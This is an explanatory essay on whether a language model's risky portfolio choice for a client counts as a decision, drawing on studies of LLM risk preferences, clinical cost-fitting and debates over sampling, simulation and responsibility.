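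Retraining replaces the old ranking, which can be recovered only if someone has kept a copy of the weights. The original Llama 3.1 8B and its almost risk-neutral version should be treated as two choosers with separate records. A provider can update an assistant's weights but keep the product's name, the system prompt and even the client's conversation history. Martha would look the same to the client, but her choices in earlier tests would no longer be good evidence of which portfolio she will pick.

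## When is a model's economic choice a decision, and whose?

A client gives an AI agent access to $40,000 and tells it only to "invest my savings". One language model puts the money into a portfolio with an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 15%. Another model, given the same instruction, picks one with 10% and 30%. This difference is expected, because fitted values of $\beta$ differ between models. But the client never said how much risk she wanted, and the developers may never have thought about it. With the second portfolio, she could lose a third of her savings in a bad year, and it isn't obvious that anyone decided she should take that risk.

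### Four conditions for a decision

A useful test should rule out a stuck key without requiring proof that the chooser has a mind. The following proposal has four conditions, and an experimenter can check each of them:

1. The pick depends on the chooser's estimate of what each option will bring.
2. When that estimate changes, the pick changes accordingly.
3. The pick stays the same when only the wording, order or layout changes.
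4. The pick follows from a ranking that also predicts the chooser's other choices.

A model that always prints "A" fails the first condition. Testing the second requires an intervention. An agent might rate bonds as safe and also buy them for every client who mentions retirement, without the rating affecting the purchase. We could test this by telling the agent that the bonds have become risky and checking whether it still buys them. Llama 3.1 8B fails the third condition, because a compact layout removed nearly all its caution. The fourth condition distinguishes a decision from an isolated reaction to a prompt. Choosers can meet all four conditions to different degrees.

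On the third condition, newer models do much better. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure payment of 5 to 15 game tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing. They estimated the sure payment at which each model switched. Then they rewrote the prompt in 37 ways that kept its content, and added 31 different sentences that shouldn't matter, for example that a financial adviser would review the answer. Leaving out the most extreme fifth of the variants, the switching point of GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 didn't move at all, and that of Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly moved. Claude Opus 5's varied by about 0.9 tokens. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 more stable than the others, but its figures show the opposite.)

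Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are steadier because they increasingly pick the option with the higher expected value. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the switching point rose from 7.57 tokens in GPT-4.1 to 9.49 in GPT-5.6. A switching point of 9.49 fits a model that gambles when the sure payment is nine tokens and takes the sure payment when it is ten. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also surprisingly insensitive to what the payoffs were and to legal constraints on the choice. A model that ignores relevant changes as well as irrelevant ones still passes the third condition, so the second condition is needed to rule it out.

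The four conditions test whether a ranking governs the choice, not where the ranking came from. A spreadsheet that scores portfolios by return and risk and buys the one with the highest score could meet all four, which may make them seem too easy to satisfy. The decision to buy clearly belongs to the person who set the penalty for risk, but with a language model, perhaps nobody chose the ranking. A system could also meet all four conditions without counting as choosing under accounts that require conscious deliberation or a chooser who regards the choice as her own.

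### Separating beliefs from costs

The most direct test of the first two conditions comes from medicine. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) described patients to a model and asked how likely each was to have a certain medical condition. In a separate prompt, they asked the model whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. If the model said it could not make a decision, they counted that as deferring.

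A chooser can make two kinds of mistake here, a false positive at cost $c_{FP}$ and a false negative at cost $c_{FN}$. Deferring has a cost $c_D$. If the chooser thinks the patient is ill with probability $p$, the expected losses are

$$L(\text{ill}) = (1-p)\,c_{FP}, \qquad L(\text{well}) = p\,c_{FN}, \qquad L(\text{defer}) = c_D$$

Suppose the three costs are 1, 4 and 0.5. The chooser should then diagnose the illness if $p$ is above 50%, rule it out if $p$ is below 12.5%, and defer in between. Yamin and colleagues assumed that a model chooses by the softmax rule, with losses set by the three costs, and looked for the cost values that made its actual decisions most likely. The decisions determine only the ratios between the costs.

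Asking a model for the probability of illness helps distinguish a strong dislike of missing illnesses from an overestimate of the risk. The method assumes that the model acts on the probability it reports. When Yamin and colleagues added random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10%, the median cost ratios changed by at most 2.5%, so random errors in the reports matter little. A systematic error could matter more. If a model always acts as if the risk were twice what it reports, the difference will appear in the fit as a dislike of missing illnesses.

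They used four tasks: structural heart disease, based on hospital records; diabetes, based on an American health survey; and fever and colic in children, based on probability models specified by clinicians. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The table shows how often each model chose the option with the lowest expected loss, first using the costs the model had stated and then using the fitted costs. In the last two columns, the decision prompt also included a probability.

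| Model | Stated costs | Fitted costs | Fitted, own estimate in prompt | Fitted, true probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

The scores in the second column are easy to overrate. Without a probability in the prompt, the models almost always deferred in some tasks, and the fit accounted for this by assigning deferral almost no penalty. A model that deferred for every patient regardless of its beliefs about them would match such a fit perfectly, but it would fail the first condition. The last two columns are better evidence because the models were more decisive there, but those prompts only require a model to compare a given number with a threshold. The models seem able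 to turn an estimate into a decision, but less reliable at using their own estimate when the prompt doesn't include it.

The costs that the models stated for missed illnesses and false alarms predicted their decisions badly. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's general statement of these costs matched none of its decisions about diabetes, while the fitted costs matched 98.6% of them. The models tended to exaggerate how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. However, the prompt asked what the costs should be in a system for supporting clinical decisions. A model could recommend one set of costs for such a system and act on another without misreporting anything about itself.

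Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The fitted ratios usually moved towards the requested ones, but some stopped short, some overshot and some moved the wrong way. GPT-5 with high reasoning reached the requested ratio most often, and DeepSeek R1 moved the wrong way most often.

The method can also split a model's losses into those due to wrong beliefs and those due to wrong costs. This involves simulating a perfectly consistent chooser with the model's probabilities and fitted costs, then using the costs the user wants to calculate the total loss from its mistakes and deferrals. If that loss is 200, and replacing the fitted costs with the user's reduces it to 150, misaligned preferences account for a quarter of the loss. Replacing the model's probabilities with the true ones gives the corresponding figure for beliefs.

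These simulations predicted fairly well how much losses would fall when the prompt specified the costs, with a correlation of 0.56 between predicted and actual reductions. The correlation rose to 0.91 when Yamin and colleagues replaced the requested costs with costs fitted to the models' new decisions. They conclude that most of the earlier error arose because the models adopted the requested costs imperfectly. The higher correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the fitted costs come from the same decisions whose losses they are supposed to predict.

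The simulations failed to predict the effects of changing beliefs. The actual gains from true probabilities tended to be slightly smaller where the simulations predicted larger ones, with a correlation of −0.26. When the simulations also let the models' apparent preferences change, the correlation was 0.75. Putting a probability in the prompt had changed those preferences, and the models acted as if deferring were worse. So the models only partly meet the second condition. Their decisions respond to a new estimate, but so does the ranking, which should have stayed fixed. If a client tells her agent that shares have a 30% chance of falling this year, she may change how cautious it is as well as its forecast.

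Yamin and colleagues stress that their method treats a model as a black box, so it describes behaviour but not the mechanism behind it. The clinical tasks are stylised, and the models' choices were hypothetical and affected no patients.

### Is sampling a kind of choosing?

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) demands much more than the four conditions, though mainly for moral responsibility. He argues that people are responsible for actions that express their commitments, which they can justify or disown. We can blame someone who deliberately deceives a friend, but usually not someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. To have a commitment, an agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself and be able to regard its actions as its own. Keshet thinks these capacities make up the kind of free will that responsibility requires.

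Keshet contrasts such thoughts with a thermometer that reads 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer is broken rather than mistaken. He thinks the outputs of language models also get their meaning from people, and that the model neither endorses nor disowns them.

Keshet argues that a model which answers "A" on one run and "B" on the next isn't thereby choosing, because a random draw from a learned distribution involves no weighing of alternatives and makes nobody the author of the result. He is right that variation doesn't amount to choice, since the results of a roulette wheel vary too.

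But the random draw can't be what prevents a model from choosing, because an operator can switch it off by using greedy decoding, which always outputs the token with the highest logit. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that the system running the model can still cause some variation at temperature zero, but the deliberate randomness is gone. If sampling were the obstacle, a model would begin to make choices as soon as someone set its temperature to zero, which is hard to believe. Keshet counts greedy decoding among the sampling strategies and says that free will doesn't depend on indeterminism, so his argument has to rest on the missing commitments.

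Human choices are noisy too, and nobody infers from this that people aren't choosing. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked Americans which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves, and repeated one of the pairs about four weeks later. People picked the same story 74% of the time. If each answer is either a true preference or a coin toss, then people answered at random about 30% of the time. The corresponding figure for GPT-5.4, answering directly at temperature 1, was 9%.

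The draw matters most when the options are almost equally likely, because the client's portfolio then depends largely on luck. In longer tasks, early draws can have large effects. For example, an agent that happens to begin by searching for bond funds may never look at shares. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial on AI agents, explains how differences in single tokens lead to differences in what an agent does.

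A person can also decide to settle a close choice by flipping a coin, but models are bad at this. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that models don't reliably produce outputs at the frequencies that match their own probability estimates, though powerful models can when the prompt supplies a random seed. Models therefore can't use the sampler's randomness at will, which supports Keshet's distinction between variation and control.

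Keshet's case that models lack the commitments is less secure. He describes training as predicting human text, with the model never learning from its own outputs. That fits pretraining, but much of post-training uses the model's own responses. He also says that models don't respond to reasons. For example, a model may say that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one. Yet the models in the medical tests did respond, imperfectly, to probabilities and costs, which are reasons for a diagnosis. Keshet could answer that reacting to a probability isn't the same as recognising it as a reason, but then it is unclear what a model could do to show that it recognises one.

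Moral responsibility is also a high standard for a decision. A four-year-old decides which ice cream she wants, although we would hold her responsible for very little. Keshet's argument is a good reason not to blame a model for the client's losses, but it leaves open whether a ranking in the model determined which portfolio the client got.

### Models as stand-ins for people

Even if a ranking determined the portfolio, the ranking may be the model's estimate of what other people want. Training text contains many discussions of what to buy and how to bargain, so a model trained on it may respond to an economic situation much as people would. Economists have made use of this possibility since Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, proposed treating a language model as a simulated human. The paper calls this simulated human *Homo silicus*,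 after *Homo economicus*, the idealised chooser of economic theory.

In one experiment by Horton and colleagues, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. In the original survey of people, 82% called an increase from $15 to $20 unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was, for example, a socialist or a libertarian, and varied the new price from $16 to $100. GPT-4 objected most when told it was a socialist or a leftist, and it generally judged larger increases less fair. In a game about dividing money, models told to care only about equity chose the equitable outcomes. Without such an instruction, some models chose the largest total payoff and others tended to choose selfishly.

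Horton and colleagues want to learn about people, not about the preferences of models. They use simulations to try out experiments cheaply, and say the results still need to be confirmed with human subjects. They also worry that a model may merely repeat published findings from its training data.

Abdel Haq and colleagues ruled out that problem by collecting GPT-5.4's answers before the human results were published. The life stories varied in income, length of life and hardship at work, among other things. On average, two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time, while GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66% of the time, or 68% if it reasoned first. Its agreement rate was higher partly because its answers were less noisy and partly because it usually agreed with the majority. They estimate that it identified the majority's true preference in 86% of pairs, or 92% with reasoning,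 though both estimates are imprecise.

When GPT-5.4 answered directly, the amounts of income it would trade for a longer life or for less hardship at work were within 50% of the human figures. When it reasoned first, they differed from the human figures by 50% to 150%.

This is strong evidence that a model can predict typical human choices. It doesn't show that a model does so by default, because the prompt told GPT-5.4 that it was an adult American. The model also predicted individuals no better when Abdel Haq and colleagues gave it each person's age, family situation and attitudes to matters such as risk and money. Its picks weren't pure predictions either, because when it answered directly, the order of the stories affected it about five times as much as it affected people, and in the opposite direction.

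Predictions of people can also be badly wrong about risk. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, gender, education, income and city of people who had chosen between lotteries in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. The models had to answer as those people. To measure risk aversion, the researchers used the utility function

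$$U(x) = \frac{x^{1-r}}{1-r}$$

where $x$ is the payoff and a higher $r$ means more caution. In Sydney, the average $r$ was 0.42 for the real respondents, 1.39 for GPT-4o's versions of them and 0.64 for o1-mini's. One of the lotteries paid 20 or 0.5 with equal probability, which is 10.25 on average. Someone with the respondents' average $r$ would swap this lottery for a sure 7.3, whereas GPT-4o's typical Sydneysider would accept 1.7.

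GPT-4o overestimated people's caution in all four cities. Song and colleagues report that both models were generally more risk-averse than people, but o1-mini was less risk-averse than the respondents in Hong Kong, with an $r$ of 0.51 compared with their 0.77. Prompts in Chinese made both models' estimates less accurate, even though most of the original Hong Kong and Nanjing data had been collected in Chinese. GPT-4o's average for Nanjing rose from 0.36 to 0.95, while the true value was 0.13.

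GPT-4o was also cautious in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio task, where nobody told it to imitate anyone. It may be predicting what people would choose in both cases and overestimating their caution, or it may have a cautious default that also affects its imitations. We can't tell which from these two results alone.

### "Invest my savings"

There are therefore four ways to read the agent's choice of portfolio. It could be the model's own decision, as defined by the four conditions, or the model could be carrying out the client's wishes. The model could also be predicting what people would choose, or continuing the prompt the way similar texts usually continue.

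| Reading | What predicts the next pick | Who should answer for it | What the client should specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own decision | The ranking behind the model's similar choices | Whoever chose this model and gave it control of the money | Limits on risk that override the model's ranking |
| Execution of her wishes | Her instructions and those of the service's operator | The client for what she asked, the operator if the agent departs from it | What the money is for, when she needs it and how much she can lose |
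| Prediction of people | What typical savers do, or what the model thinks they do | Whoever passed off a forecast about others as advice for her | What makes her different from a typical saver |
| Habit of text | The wording, order and style of the prompt | The developer and operator, who should have tested for it | A fixed form of request and a rule that software can check |

An experimenter could distinguish these readings. If the agent is executing the client's wishes, its pick should change when she says she will need the money next year. If it is predicting people, its pick should match its answer when we ask what most savers would choose, even when that answer is wrong. If the pick is a habit, it should change when we reword the request. If the pick survives the rewording, differs from the model's forecast of other people and fits its choices in other tasks, the first reading is the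 best one left, though several readings can be partly true at once.

The second reading can't explain why the two models differ, because both received the same instruction. A client who says "Invest my savings" doesn't say how much risk she wants, so each model had to choose the risk on some other basis. An agent can therefore faithfully do what a client asked and still determine the most important feature of her portfolio without her.

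Responsibility stays with people on all four readings. Keshet assigns it to designers, deployers, users and institutions, and one can agree without accepting his theory of commitment. An investment firm usually answers to its clients for what its employees choose, even when the employees used their own judgement. The readings differ on which person failed to do something. A client who gave clear limits has met her responsibility. If she gave none, an operator who advertises automatic investing should have expected that and made the agent ask for them.

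Asking the client a question is a form of deferral. She can answer a question about risk in a minute, while the wrong portfolio could cost her thousands of dollars. Under almost any sensible weighting of her time against her money, an agent that knows nothing about her circumstances should ask before it buys anything.

She can also settle the choice herself by setting a limit. Suppose she will accept at most a 10% chance of losing more than 15% in a year. If returns follow a bell curve, the first portfolio has about an 8% chance of such a loss and the second about a 20% chance. Only the first meets her limit, whatever either model's attitude to risk. In the medical tests, the models often only partly followed the costs they were given, so having ordinary software check the limit before the order goes out is safer than telling the agent in the prompt to be careful.

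For choices that no limit covers, she could look for a model with a suitable risk profile. Mikaelson and colleagues describe a model by how cautious it is on average, how much its caution varies between domains, and how sharply it switches from one option to the other. They warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does as an agent. Buchanan and Foster also warn that risk preferences measured on portfolios may not carry over to other areas, as people's often don't. A model that suits her for investing may be a poor choice for deciding how much home insurance to buy.

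### What delegation doesn't need

A client who delegates choices to a model needs its policy to be stable, tested and suited to her purposes, whether or not the model has preferences. A fund that tracks a share index has no preferences, and people trust it with their savings because they know what it will do. Even a learned pattern of text would be good enough if it reliably produced suitable portfolios. Stability alone is not enough, because a model that always maximises expected value is very predictable but would put a retired client's savings into the riskier portfolio every time.

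To claim that the model has an interest in the outcome, we would also have to show that its ranking concerns something that can go well or badly for the model itself. The model's own tasks are better candidates than a client's portfolio, but even a stable ranking of tasks doesn't show that the model is worse off when it gets one it ranked lower. Showing that also requires a theory of welfare, such as the view that frustrated desires are bad for whoever has them, or that only feelings affect welfare.

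Bargaining has different requirements. Suppose a developer offers a model more of the tasks it prefers if it reports its own mistakes. The offer can work only if the model believes it and behaves differently because of it. So far, offering models prizes has done little to improve their writing. The other party to the deal must also still exist when the reward is due, which is doubtful if the conversation has ended or someone has retrained the weights.

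A reward may still work without an agreement, just as a dog will sit for a biscuit. An agreement requires each side to treat its promise as binding, even if it would later benefit from breaking it. The commitment Keshet demands is more than a client needs from an agent that invests her savings, but a developer who relies on a model's promise needs something close to it.
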